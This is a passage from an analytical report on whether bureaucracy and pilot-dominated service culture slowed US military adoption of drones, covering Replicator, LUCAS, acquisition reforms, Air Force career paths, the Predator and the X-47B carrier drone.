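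Since 2016 the Pentagon has had a faster route for prototypes and early production, which programs are supposed to complete within five years. Of the 40 programs that used it between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with immature technology, and GAO found that such programs struggled to deliver anything troops could use. The F-15EX, by contrast, reached full-rate production within five years. It is a new version of a 1970s fighter, so its important technologies were mature from the start, which would rarely be true of a completely new aircraft.

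Before the Pentagon can buy a major weapon in quantity, the law requires a test under realistic combat conditions with the kind of troops who would use it. Steckler cites a RAND estimate that testing accounts for 21 percent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons. The Pentagon's testing office, which lost nearly three-quarters of its staff in 2025, reports the results to the secretary and to Congress. A bad report gives critics in the Pentagon or Congress a reason to stop the program.

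The MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter for finding and tracking targets, shows how long procurement can take. Military commanders declared an urgent need for it in 2011. The Navy gave Northrop Grumman a $262 million contract in 2012, and the aircraft flew a year later, partly because the company had converted an existing commercial helicopter. But the Navy was not cleared to use it in operations until 2019, after six more years of development and safety assessments. Accidents in 2020 grounded the fleet for months, and in 2024 the Navy decided to retire it.

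The Fire Scout is poor evidence that crewed fleets cause delay. The Navy wanted the aircraft, and Steckler does not suggest that anyone was protecting crewed helicopters from it. The accidents suggest that the aircraft had real problems for testers to find. Still, a need that commanders called urgent went unmet for eight years while the Navy's crewed helicopters did the work.

A weapon that passes its tests still needs a factory, and companies are reluctant to build one without firm orders. People in the defense industry call the gap between a working prototype and a funded program the "valley of death." When Hicks had her staff map the whole process, they found several such gaps, including one between becoming a program and reaching production at a useful scale. An established program has already crossed these gaps and has a production line, suppliers, a test record and a contract that the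 service can extend.

### The Replicator initiative

In August 2023 Hicks announced Replicator, an attempt to get through these steps much faster and field "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Attritable systems are cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them. Hicks wanted them to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), officials stressed that the systems would supplement the more expensive weapons, not replace them.

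Hicks kept the plan within a small group until the speech because previous reformers had seen other offices dilute or delay their ideas. At the first meeting of senior leaders a month later, some of the services wanted more market research, and one asked for a definition of "attritable" that would not conflict with its other modernization plans. This is mild evidence of organizational interest, and it comes from people who were trying to overcome that interest.

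The requirement stage went quickly. Hicks approved the first group of systems in December 2023, less than four months after the announcement. Her team had officials confirm a need together on one secure call instead of passing a memo from office to office for weeks, as they normally would. Most of the usual one to two years was therefore avoidable, at least for systems that already existed and had a powerful sponsor.

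Funding Replicator was harder. In July 2023, Senate appropriators had refused to give the Pentagon general authority to start new programs between budgets. Hicks therefore paid for Replicator from the services' existing programs, without a separate budget line, at a planned cost of about $500 million a year for two years. Congress then passed the 2024 budget six months late.

In the meantime the Pentagon asked to shift $300 million of 2023 money through reprogramming, which for larger sums needs the approval of four committees. Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican, warned against taking the money from anti-ship missiles. Hicks and Sherman say the department offered money from programs that were spending too slowly to use it. Senate appropriators canceled those budget lines and wrote the money into the 2024 law. The first systems reached troops in late spring 2024, about nine months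 after the announcement.

By the August 2025 deadline, Replicator had delivered hundreds of systems. The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025). DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025) reported that the Pentagon would not disclose the program's status, cost or progress. T.S. Allen, who had directed the first phase at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, said thousands more were on contract when he left that summer. He called the result "sort of, mission accomplished," according to Aviation Today (2025). Hicks and Sherman, who left office in January 2025, say they do not know whether the Pentagon met the goal on time and that it may have done so since. On the public evidence, the Pentagon missed the deadline by a wide margin.

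Most of the drones delivered were AeroVironment Switchblades, which fly to their target and explode on it. They had struggled in Ukraine, where Russian jamming was heavier than their early testing had prepared them for. Steckler puts their price at about $100,000 each, compared with less than $1,000 for most expendable drones in Ukraine. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Switchblade 600 that Replicator bought flies farther and carries a larger warhead than a typical drone in Ukraine. But the Congressional Research Service asks whether Replicator's systems have enough range for a war in the Pacific, which is what they were bought for.

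Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a key reason for the disappointing results. The money belonged to the services, so they required the team to use their existing contracts. A committee drawn from the services chose the aircraft, and some of its officers may have lacked the technical expertise needed. Two offices then managed the Switchblade purchase, one for the aircraft and one for the munition. Using the services' budgets avoided a fight with Congress over a new program, but it favored products the services already knew how to buy. This helped an established drone, as it would have helped an established crewed platform.

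Replicator's problem was turning money into deliveries by the deadline. The price per drone did not make its goal impossible, since $500 million would buy 5,000 Switchblades at $100,000 each, although the program also had to pay for software, sea drones and other aircraft. Steckler partly blames a weak industrial base, which would have slowed production even if every approval had been instant. Bill Greenwalt, a defense analyst, told a House hearing in October 2023 that the Pentagon's acquisition system was "simply not capable" of meeting the timetable except in very limited circumstances.

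### LUCAS and why it moved faster

The Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS) is a one-way attack drone, which destroys itself when it hits its target. SpektreWorks, an Arizona company that may have as few as 15 employees, copied the design from Iran's Shahed-136 and won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025. In December, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced a task force to use the drones. According to The Jerusalem Post, the announcement came four months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered faster purchases of cheap drones.

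Later that month the USS Santa Barbara, a Littoral Combat Ship, became the first ship to launch a LUCAS (NAVCENT, *U.S. Navy in Middle East Employs Attack Drone at Sea*, 2025), so in this case a crewed platform helped bring a new drone into service. American forces first used LUCAS in combat on February 28, 2026, in strikes on Iran (Defense News, 2026).

The time from contract to combat was short, but much of the development had probably happened before the contract. SpektreWorks already sold the FLM 136, a target drone that imitates a Shahed so that air-defense crews can practice shooting it down. *SpektreWorks LUCAS* (Parsch, 2025) describes LUCAS as most likely an armed version of the FLM 136. If so, the Pentagon bought a weapon whose airframe already flew, much as it did with the F-15EX.

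The contract's funding also came by a different route, a program called Accelerate the Procurement and Fielding of Innovative Technologies, which Congress created in 2022 to help small firms sell products that are ready for production. No service had to give up part of its own budget or choose LUCAS over a favored program. Central Command wanted the drone for a region where it expected to fight, whereas Replicator was meant to prepare for a possible war with China.

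The Pentagon had bought quickly under similar conditions before. In 2007, during the Iraq war, Defense Secretary Robert Gates made mine-resistant trucks the department's top purchasing priority, although no senior official supported his plan. GAO later attributed the program's success to proven technology, minimal requirements, and production that overlapped with testing. Hicks and Sherman quote its former manager for the Marine Corps, who thought most programs could not repeat that success because they lacked steady support from the top and an almost unlimited budget. LUCAS had a small budget, but its requirement was simple, its design was proven, and a war made it urgent.

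LUCAS is a weaker guide to buying drones in bulk. Under Replicator, the Pentagon promised thousands of systems of several kinds, a much larger task than a $30 million contract. Steckler notes that SpektreWorks' capacity to produce more remains unclear. The Pentagon is trying to expand that capacity. *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) describes Army plans for its own units to use LUCAS against distant targets such as warships. *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* (Altman, 2026) reports that the company Machina won $9 million in November 2026 to prove that it could build the drones with robots at remote sites.

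### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon abolished JCIDS in 2025. That November, it published a strategy for faster buying that shifts from managing each weapon separately to managing groups of related weapons. Portfolio acquisition executives, each responsible for a group, replaced the program executive offices. This should prevent the split that complicated the Switchblade purchase.

The defense policy act for 2026 supports the same change and pushes the department to buy more commercial products. It also requires the secretary to ensure that the system puts users' needs first and tests its choices in experiments with those users.

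An executive with authority over a whole portfolio could in principle take money from an aging aircraft and spend it on a drone that does the same job, which would directly reduce the advantage of existing programs. But the executive may be just as attached to the aircraft as the old office was, particularly if it accounts for most of the portfolio's budget. Consolidation also has a mixed record. A single office has managed the F-35 for three services since 2001, and Steckler reports more than a decade of delays and $250 billion in cost growth.

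It is too early to judge the reforms by GAO's figures, since most of the programs in its 2026 assessment began long before the reforms. Early results for drones are better. A new manager for uncrewed systems delivered more than 25,000 autonomous and counter-drone systems to Central Command in 2026, according to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). That is far more than Replicator had delivered by its deadline, but the total includes weapons for shooting drones down and comes from a Pentagon announcement during a period of conflict with Iran.

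Another test is Drone Dominance, a competition for more than $1 billion in Pentagon contracts. The criteria include ease of use and speed of production. SkyFall, a Ukrainian company working with the British firm Skycutter, won the first phase with 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten ahead of the runner-up.

The result suggests that competition can find good drones quickly and that American manufacturers were behind. One drone manufacturer quoted by Steckler says building in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive" because the government restricts Chinese parts. Faster approvals will not solve that cost problem. A pilot controls the winning drone through a fiber-optic cable, so buying it in large numbers would add uncrewed weapons without adding much autonomy.

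Steckler objects to abolishing JCIDS mainly because the process, though slow, provided clarity. An approved requirement showed companies what to build and gave buyers a standard to judge it by. Without minimum standards, companies may guess wrong about what to build, and the services may buy drones that cannot work together. The executives have also taken on work that specialists used to do, such as checking airworthiness and cybersecurity, after the department lost about 8 percent of its civilian staff in 2025. Most programs GAO surveyed reported problems with their acquisition workforce.

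GAO's criticism of the old system was somewhat different. It objected that officials fixed detailed requirements years before anyone had built the weapon, so the result could be obsolete by the time it was delivered. It recommends starting from a broad statement of need and refining it as users try early versions. That would preserve much of what Steckler values if the Pentagon writes the statement down. For an attack drone, the statement could be short, covering range, resistance to jamming and the ability to share data with other units. GAO also wants programs on the fast route to start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon has agreed.

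None of these reforms requires Congress to pass a budget on time. Hicks's team put on-time budgets and more freedom to move money at the top of its remaining requests to Congress. Under the current stopgap, a portfolio executive who finds a better drone will usually have to wait for Congress before starting a program to buy it.

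## Service culture and careers

Even if procurement were faster, senior officers would still choose what to buy, and most of them rose by commanding crewed platforms. The best-documented case is the US Air Force, which only pilots have ever led.

### From cockpit to command

An Air Force pilot who wants to become a general normally has to command a squadron, then a group of squadrons, then a wing, which usually runs a whole base. In *The Glass Ceiling for Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, Spinetta (2013), an F-15 pilot who had also held command in the drone force, checked the official biographies of the pilots then serving as generals. All but one, who was also a physician, had commanded a wing, as had every chief of staff of the previous 50 years.

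Officers who rise this way go on to choose both the next generation of leaders and its weapons. Boards of senior officers decide who is promoted and who commands a wing. Air Combat Command, which only former wing commanders had led, oversees the development and purchase of combat aircraft, including drones. A drone that takes over a fighter's mission means fewer fighter squadrons and eventually fewer wings for fighter pilots to command. The officers who write the drone's requirements would therefore be reducing the command posts through which they and their protégés advanced. Even officers acting in good faith may favor fighters, because a general with 25 years in fighters knows in detail what they can do but may know drones mainly through their failures.

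By Spinetta's count, fighter pilots led 26 wings in 2013, while the drone force had one, at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. The 26 include several test and base-support wings, so the comparison slightly overstates the gap. But bomber pilots had three wings, although the Air Force had nearly twice as many drones as bombers. The Creech commander was responsible for eight squadrons, while a fighter wing normally had two or three. The Air Force placed its other drone squadrons under wings led by fighter, bomber or special operations officers.

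The rules for choosing wing commanders also worked against drone pilots. The 2012 selection board had categories for fighters, bombers, transport aircraft and flying radar stations, but none for drones. To compete as a fighter pilot, an officer needed 50 hours in a fighter during the previous seven years. The Air Force waived this requirement for officers who had been flying training aircraft, but not for those flying drones. An officer who had spent a whole career on drones could not compete in any category.

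Promotions at lower ranks are harder to interpret. Two senior senators complained in 2012 that the share of drone officers promoted to major had fallen from 96 to 78 percent in five years, while the rate in other fields stayed between 91 and 96 percent. But the Air Force had filled its first drone units partly with pilots who had failed medical tests or had not volunteered, so some may have been weaker candidates for promotion. The chief of staff, Gen. Norton Schwartz, admitted in 2008 that personnel policies had turned the drone force into a "leper colony."

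Stephen Rosen, a scholar of military innovation, argues that new ways of fighting spread only as fast as the young officers who practice them reach senior rank. The Air Force created a separate career field for drone pilots in October 2010. A pilot following the field's model career goes before the promotion board for brigadier general in about the 24th year, so officers who joined at the start would do so around 2034. By 2019, a pilot from the field had become a squadron commander.

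### Builder's service identities

In *The Masks of War* (1989), RAND analyst Carl Builder described each military service as having a lasting personality. The Navy reveres tradition and independent command at sea, the Army sees itself as the nation's loyal servant, and the Air Force identifies with flight and advanced technology. On this account, pilots may resist drones even when their careers are safe, because they believe that an air force exists to fly.

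Builder returned to the subject in *The Icarus Syndrome*. In War Room's *The Drone Elegy*, Kinney, a National Guard colonel, and Rayman, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, quote his judgment that when missiles, spacecraft and uncrewed aircraft appeared, the aviators showed their "real affection was for their airplanes."

Identity and career interest usually push fighter pilots toward the same view of drones, so their effects are hard to separate. If a fighter pilot at the top rank, with no promotion left to protect, still opposed drones, that would suggest identity was the reason. However, several of the most important supporters of drones were generals who had been fighter pilots and had no further promotion to seek.

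### Lightning Bugs over Vietnam

The Lightning Bug was a jet-powered reconnaissance drone that the Air Force developed from Ryan Aeronautical's Firebee drone. After Soviet-built missiles shot down an American U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union in 1960 and another over Cuba in 1962, killing its pilot, American leaders put much more money into aircraft that could take pictures without risking a crew. A transport plane launched the Lightning Bug in flight, and a helicopter caught it in midair when it returned.

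*Lightning in a Bottle* (Whitmore, 2017) describes how drones flew low over heavily defended parts of North Vietnam. In the 30 days after December 20, 1972, they flew 100 missions to photograph bomb damage around Hanoi. By 1980 the Air Force had no such aircraft left.

Whitmore, who served on bombers before flying drones, blames Air Force culture. Strategic Air Command, the bomber force that dominated the service in the 1950s and 1960s, had run the drone program. The war strengthened its rival, Tactical Air Command, whose fighter pilots were gaining control of the Air Force. The drones therefore lost their sponsor just as officers less interested in them took over.

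The cultural explanation is plausible, but the war ended at the same time, so the Air Force no longer needed daily pictures of Hanoi. Either could explain why it dropped the drones, and the episode cannot show which mattered more. It does show that the bomber generals were willing to use a pilotless aircraft for a mission they valued when sending a crew had become politically difficult.

### The Predator

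The Predator is a better test, because demand for it kept rising. It was a slow, propeller-driven reconnaissance drone that could fly for more than 24 hours. The Pentagon ordered it in 1994, after the White House had found that satellites and crewed spy planes could not keep a steady watch on the war in Bosnia. When Predators first deployed in 1995, flying from Albania over Bosnia, their pilots came from the Army, Navy and Marines, and the Air Force sent none.

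Gen. Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force chief of staff and a fighter pilot, then set out to win the program for his service. An Air Force squadron was operating Predators over Bosnia by September 1996, and the service gained control of the whole program the next year. Kinney and Rayman repeat an account that Air Combat Command staff laughed and snorted as the Navy briefed them on the aircraft. Gen. John Jumper, another fighter pilot, pushed to arm it. A Predator first test-fired a Hellfire missile in January 2001, and Predators made their first combat strike on October 7, the opening day of the war in Afghanistan.

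Almost six years later, the Air Force was flying only eight Predator patrols. Each patrol had enough aircraft and crews to keep one drone overhead around the clock, which took about 80 people. Defense Secretary Robert Gates wanted far more patrols for Iraq and Afghanistan, and demanded 18 within a year and later 60. In June 2008 he dismissed the secretary of the Air Force and its chief of staff, Gen. Michael Moseley. The main official reason was the service's careless handling of nuclear weapons, but quarrels over drones and fighters had contributed. Gates replaced Moseley with Schwartz, the first chief who had flown neither fighters nor bombers.

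By 2015 the Air Force was flying 65 patrols with Predators and the larger Reaper. The dismissals do not fully explain the increase, since Gates had begun pressing for more patrols a year before them. He also added $2 billion to the Air Force budget for the expansion, according to Grant (2020), in *Military Innovation in the Third Age of U.S. Unmanned Aviation, 1991–2015*, a dissertation by an Air Force lieutenant colonel.

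Gates blamed culture. He recalled that when he ran the CIA in 1992, the Air Force declined to develop a drone with him because people joined the service to fly. But Air Force leaders also argued that a Predator could survive only where the enemy had almost no air defenses, and that using it left less money and fewer pilots for a war with a stronger opponent. Fogleman, who had fought to acquire the Predator, told Grant that there was little strategic thinking in the Pentagon in those years. Pilots also complained that fighters had to fly around the zones set aside for drones, which delayed them on the way to urgent targets.

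The resistance is harder to defend where little money was at stake. The Air Force insisted that only officers could fly its drones, although the Army used enlisted soldiers for similar aircraft. The 2017 defense policy act required the Air Force to train enlisted pilots. It began with the Global Hawk, which carries no weapons and already had more officer pilots than it needed. One general argued that the real shortage was of instructors, a problem enlisted recruits would not solve. If so, the Global Hawk program seems to have had no purpose except to satisfy Congress.

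The drone crews adopted some of the same culture. One officer told Grant that crews paid small fines for calling the ground control station anything but a "cockpit."

### Apaches and Shadows

In 2006 an Army unit in Iraq called Task Force ODIN began sending drones out with Apache attack helicopters. Steckler reports that A.T. Ball, who commanded the brigade involved, estimated that missions succeeded 80 percent of the time when the aircraft worked alone and up to 95 percent when they worked together. Ball had an interest in the result, and the figures come without a definition of success or a number of missions, so they are better evidence that teaming helped than of how much it helped.

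The task force mixed armed and unarmed drones, changed the mix to suit each mission and kept upgrading its equipment. From 2014 the Army tried to make teaming permanent by putting Apaches in the same squadrons as the Shadow, an older, unarmed reconnaissance drone it already owned. The Shadow mainly replaced a scout helicopter that the Army was retiring, and an Apache pilot could take control of it from the cockpit. The first battalion to convert was due to finish training in May 2015, according to the U.S. Army's *First unit fields Apache-Shadow combo*.

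Shephard's *Shadows and Apaches team for Iraq ops* reported officials' view that pairing Shadows with Apaches had made a "significant impact" during the first tour, and the Army planned ten such squadrons. But Steckler, who served in one of them, says the Shadow was becoming obsolete and some units deploying to combat left theirs at home because they had better reconnaissance aircraft. The Army nevertheless kept the program going until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its best aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing.

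The Army treated the drone as an accessory to the helicopter. Maj. Gen. Michael Lundy, who ran the Army's aviation center, called teaming the two a "critical component" of future fighting, according to War on the Rocks. Yet he warned in 2016 against buying many more drones: "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms." Separately, officers were reluctant to report failure. Those who said the program was working did well, and those who doubted it had few ways to tell anyone senior. This reluctance kept an aging drone in service and could as easily protect a bad crewed aircraft.

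The Army has since cut both crewed and uncrewed aircraft. In 2024 it canceled a new crewed scout helicopter and ended the Shadow drone in the same announcement, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces Aviation Investment Rebalance*. Russia's heavy helicopter losses in Ukraine had led Army leaders to doubt that such aircraft could survive, according to The War Horse's *Army cuts helicopter units*. In 2025 the Army disbanded air cavalry squadrons and dropped its planned successor to the Shadow after about seven years of work. The vice chief of staff said that the drone under development "didn't meet our needs," according to Defense News' *Army halts tactical UAS competition without clear plan forward* (2025). An organization simply protecting its helicopters would not have made all of these decisions.

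### The missile that bomber pilots adopted

Culture alone does not decide what a service buys. The Air Force adopted the intercontinental ballistic missile in the 1950s even though bomber pilots held nearly all its senior posts and the missile did the bomber's most important job without a crew. Gen. Curtis LeMay, who led Strategic Air Command, ranked missiles last among his command's funding priorities. He argued that missiles would become reliable only after long experience in the field, but they could not get that experience without funding.

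In May 1954 Gen. Thomas White, then vice chief of staff, overruled him and made Atlas, the first American intercontinental missile, the Air Force's top research priority. Six months later White directed the program toward an operational weapon. He became chief of staff in 1957 and told his generals they could not afford both the missiles and an indefinite commitment to the existing bombers. In 1958 he created a career field for missile officers and ordered that their badge carry no pilot's wings. When a list of candidates for brigadier general had too many bomber pilots, he sent it back. By 1964, four years after the first missile squadrons became operational, the Air Force had six missile wings.

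Builder gave a less flattering explanation, which Kinney and Rayman endorse. The Army and Navy were also building ballistic missiles, and after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, the Air Force feared losing missiles and space to the other two services. Sputnik may explain why the rest of the Air Force came to accept ballistic missiles, but it cannot explain White's decision, which he made in 1954.

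White was a pilot, but he had spent much of his career as a military attaché, so he had less invested in bombers than his colleagues. The episode shows that a dominant specialty cannot always block a rival weapon. It still supports the career mechanism, because the change needed a leader from outside the specialty, and White evidently thought it would not last unless missile officers could become generals.

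### Grant's ten drones

Grant traced ten Air Force and Navy drone programs between 1991 and 2015 and tested four explanations of what happened to them:

- **Threat:** a service accepts an advanced drone only when it faces an outside threat that its existing forces cannot handle.
- **Institutions:** a service buys the drone only when its own leaders, Congress, the defense secretary and industry all support it.
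- **Culture:** the preferences of the dominant group in the service decide.
- **Warrior identity:** a service resists a weapon to the extent that it changes the kind of combat from which its members draw their identity.

Grant treated the last of these more as an exercise in logic than as something he could test. He scored each drone on its autonomy, performance, mission, technology and payload, and used the scores to class it as high, medium or low. He counted a drone as strongly adopted if it entered a core fighting branch and substantially changed the service's organization or staffing, and as weakly adopted if the service used it without changing its own main missions or identity.

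| Drone | Service | Class | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RQ-3 DarkStar, stealthy reconnaissance | Air Force | High | Rejected |
| X-45, combat | Air Force | High | Rejected |
| X-47, carrier-based combat | Navy | High | Rejected |
| UCLASS, carrier-based successor to the X-47 | Navy | High | Rejected |
| MQ-9 Reaper, armed reconnaissance | Air Force | Medium | Strongly adopted |
| RQ-4 Global Hawk, reconnaissance | Air Force | Medium | Weakly adopted |
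| MQ-4C Triton, maritime reconnaissance | Navy | Medium | Adopted slowly |
| MQ-8 Fire Scout, helicopter | Navy | Medium | Adopted slowly |
| MQ-1 Predator, armed reconnaissance | Air Force | Low | Weakly adopted |
| RQ-2 Pioneer, reconnaissance | Navy | Low | Weakly adopted |

*Source: Grant.*

The drones that entered service all had a military problem to solve, mature technology and steady funding. In peacetime and in long wars, institutional support had the strongest influence on whether a drone entered service, though a crisis could briefly outweigh it. Culture mostly affected how fast and how fully a service adopted a drone. Grant also found that fighter pilots became less partisan as they rose in rank. He thinks observers overrate culture because it often coincides with the other causes.

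Sensible objections to drones can look like prejudice in favor of crewed aircraft. Officers had practical reasons to distrust the Pioneer, a drone the Navy bought in 1986 to spot targets for battleship guns. It flew more than 300 missions in the 1991 Gulf War, but the early model had 363 serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours, compared with a usual acceptable rate of 15 to 25 for military aircraft. Sailors also had to catch it in a net on deck.

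One large weakness in Grant's findings is that culture may influence what counts as a military need. In the Air Force, a command led by fighter pilots often decided whether a need existed, and the same officers helped decide which programs received steady money. Grant reports, for example, that Air Force budgets generally favored improvements that protected pilots over drone programs, even though drones remove the risk to the pilot entirely. If culture does shape need, comparing need with culture will understate culture's effect.

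The table also does not separate cultural resistance from immature technology or high cost, any of which would explain why the services rejected all four of the most advanced drones. Those drones also had the missions closest to those of crewed combat aircraft. Grant relied on his own judgment to weigh the causes, drew many of his Navy interviews from one school, and did not include Army programs.

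Within the Navy, resistance to drones seems to have depended on whether they threatened people's jobs. Grant heard little hostility to the Fire Scout from helicopter pilots, who were not asked to fly it or give up their missions. He heard more hostility to the Triton, whose squadrons the Navy staffed partly by ordering crewed patrol pilots to switch. Despite its milder reception, the Fire Scout was slow to field. Its first version performed poorly, and two upgrades over about a decade delayed the decision on full production until 2011.

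### Rivalry and belief

In *Reluctant innovators?* (*Small Wars and Insurgencies*, 2020), DeVore agrees that pilots resisted drones but explains differently why they gave way. He argues that Air Force and naval aviation leaders never put drones ahead of crewed aircraft of their own accord, and that politicians knew too little about the technology to force them. In his account, the aviators adopted drones to avoid losing the mission to the CIA, the Army and the Navy's surface sailors, who each wanted drones.

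The Predator's early history fits DeVore's argument well. Its predecessor, the Gnat, flew for the CIA, and Fogleman moved to take over the Predator after watching the Army run it. He told Grant that rivalry was not his only reason, since the Gulf War had exposed a shortage of battlefield reconnaissance. The argument fits the years after 2007 less well. The Air Force already owned the Predator by then, and a politician, Gates, made it fly eight times as many patrols after others had shown him what the aircraft could do. Rivalry probably explains why the Air Force took over the Predator, and civilian pressure explains most of the later growth in its use.

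Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald put more weight on ideas. In *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025), they argue that the beliefs that technology was bringing a revolution in warfare and that Americans would not tolerate casualties shaped which uncrewed weapons the Pentagon bought, and that each service favored the weapons that matched its idea of itself. At the book's launch at the Hoover Institution, Schneider said the Air Force had been more likely than other services to adopt uncrewed systems, but in ways that served its core idea of strategic air power. She also said that wars push services to change, but that they tend to return to familiar practices in peacetime.

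This corrects the simple view that pilots hate drones. But Wes Hutto, who reviewed the book for Strategic Studies Quarterly, found its account of causes ambiguous. The book credits determined individuals with promoting particular weapons, but the history it recounts suggests that wars mostly determined which weapons were adopted. Hutto also notes that the book attributes the Air Force's desire for drones to its insecurity as an independent service. If culture can explain both why the Air Force resisted drones and why it took them over, a cultural explanation needs to predict which will happen. The clearest prediction remains that a service will accept drones in a supporting role and resist those that would replace its main platform.

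### How much of the delay culture explains

Culture helps explain how many drones a service has, what role it gives them and how it treats their operators, but it is a poor explanation of whether a service will use uncrewed weapons at all. Pilots led the Air Force when it adopted the Lightning Bug, the intercontinental missile and the Predator.

The best evidence that service culture slowed adoption comes from decisions that cost little, because budgets and immature technology are least able to explain them. They do not explain why flying a training aircraft kept an officer eligible to command a wing while flying a Predator over Afghanistan did not. They also explain little of the Air Force's resistance to letting one person control several drones, since the Army went ahead with it. The motives behind expensive decisions are less clear. In 2012 the Air Force halved its planned Reaper purchases,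 from 48 a year to 24, while calling new fighters essential. Its leaders may have been protecting fighters, but two wars against lightly armed enemies were also winding down.

Reluctance can account for at most about six years of the Predator's delay, from the first armed strike in 2001 to the start of rapid expansion in 2007. The true figure is probably lower, because the Air Force also had to train crews, lease satellite capacity and find analysts to watch the video, and nobody knew how long the wars would last. Even so, by 2007 the Predator was a proven aircraft that commanders wanted more of, and the Air Force expanded its use quickly once Gates insisted.

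His pressure did less for the careers of drone pilots. In 2013, nearly 12 years after the first Predator strike, the drone force still had only one wing, and only fighter pilots had ever commanded it.

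## Carrier drones from the X-47B to the MQ-25

In July 2013, the US Navy landed an uncrewed jet on an aircraft carrier. More than 13 years later, the Navy has no uncrewed jet in regular carrier service, and the one it is buying will refuel crewed fighters rather than drop bombs. This case is a good test of whether legacy platforms delay autonomous ones, because the Navy had both a drone that did well in trials and a fleet of crewed jets that an armed version might have displaced.

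### The joint program and its end in 2006

In August 1997, before the Navy had started, the Air Force began work on a combat drone with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's office for high-risk research. The Air Force wanted an aircraft that could attack enemy radars and missile launchers without risking a crew. Boeing built two demonstrators, the X-45As, which first flew in 2002. Roger Connor, a curator at the National Air and Space Museum, notes that one of them was the first drone to fire a weapon autonomously in a test.

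The Navy followed in 1999, though it had no pressing need for such a drone. In its 1998 long-range plan, it had not expected to field serious uncrewed aircraft until 2015 or later. According to Grant, DARPA proposed a carrier version of the Air Force project and the chief of naval operations accepted. Northrop Grumman built a small test aircraft, the X-47A, largely with its own money, and flew it once, in February 2003.

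Two months earlier, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's office had ordered DARPA to merge the two projects to save money. The merged program, called Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems, required a larger drone that could carry 4,500 pounds and strike targets about 1,700 miles away. But the Air Force mainly wanted a drone to attack air defenses, while the Navy wanted one that could patrol for long periods with weapons aboard. Grant found that serving both needs added cost and forced compromises that frustrated both services. In 2005 Congress cut the program's funding, concerned that its managers had not coordinated properly with either service.

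The Pentagon ended the joint program in its 2006 strategy review. It told the Air Force to start on a new bomber and the Navy to develop a long-range carrier drone that could refuel in the air. According to *The Navy's Incredible Shrinking Drone*, published by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), the Air Force was happy to develop a crewed bomber instead.

Connor says the Air Force lost interest because it was also trying to absorb a fast-growing fleet of armed drones for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, although the decision looks like a service trading a drone for a crewed aircraft. Gen. John Jumper, then the Air Force chief of staff, had said in early 2005 that he wanted the X-45 to get beyond "being a novelty" and meet "real requirements." Jumper had pushed to arm the Predator, so his impatience probably came from doubts about the X-45 rather than a dislike of drones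 in general.

### The X-47B at sea

The Navy continued alone, and in August 2007 it gave Northrop Grumman a $635.8 million contract to build two X-47Bs, tailless jets with 62-foot wingspans. It wanted them only to prove that a large drone could operate on and around a carrier. The first one flew in February 2011.

To land on a carrier, an aircraft has to catch a steel wire with its hook while the deck is moving. On May 14, 2013, an X-47B took off by catapult from the USS George H.W. Bush, and on July 10 it landed on the same ship with software flying the approach. It was the first drone of its kind to do either.

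Accounts of these trials seem to conflict. According to *Was it wise or foolish for U.S. Navy to choose a refueling*, a 2016 article in Aerospace America, the X-47B succeeded in all seven of its carrier landings in 2013, catching the third wire each time and touching down within seven centimeters of its target. Grant, however, reports that soon after the first landing, the drone detected a fault in its navigation system and diverted to an airfield in Virginia.

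Both accounts can be right. Grant counts five landings with the hook on another carrier, the USS Theodore Roosevelt, in November 2013, which leaves two for July. The total of seven therefore covers only completed landings and leaves out the diverted attempt. The November trials also included seven wave-offs, in which an aircraft breaks off its approach and climbs away. Controllers ordered five and the drone started two by itself. An aircraft with a faulty navigation system ought to divert, so the diversion counts in favor of the safety software. But the phrase "all seven" overstates how reliable the whole system was, and a drone that diverted often would be of little use far from land.

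In August 2014 an X-47B shared the landing pattern with crewed jets and kept to the Navy's standard 90-second interval. On April 22, 2015, it took on about 4,000 pounds of fuel from a tanker, the first time a drone had refueled in the air. That completed the planned tests. After spending about $1.4 billion on the program, the Navy put both aircraft into storage.

Connor points out that the X-47B trials never tested weapons or surveillance sensors, so they did not show that a drone could survive over defended territory or choose a target there. In 2005, the program's managers told government auditors that targeting and autonomous operation were the most mature technologies and that carrier operations needed much more work. Ten years later, Northrop Grumman had solved the problem of carrier operations, but the Navy had not yet tried the technologies the managers had considered more mature.

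### Five years of argument over UCLASS

The Navy began planning a drone for the fleet before the trials finished. In June 2011 the council of senior officers that approved major requirements endorsed a program called Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike (UCLASS). The aircraft would watch large areas for long periods, survive enemy defenses and carry out precise attacks.

In December 2012 the council rewrote the requirement so that the drone would mainly gather intelligence in airspace without serious defenses. Most observers took this as a way to cut costs. The council also wanted 24 aircraft in service by 2020.

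Surveillance and strike missions require different aircraft designs. A surveillance drone that stays up for a day needs long, slender wings and a lot of fuel, while a strike drone that must evade radar needs a stealthy shape and has to carry its bombs internally, where they take up room that fuel could use. Designers can compromise, but a drone built for endurance will be easier to shoot down and will carry fewer weapons.

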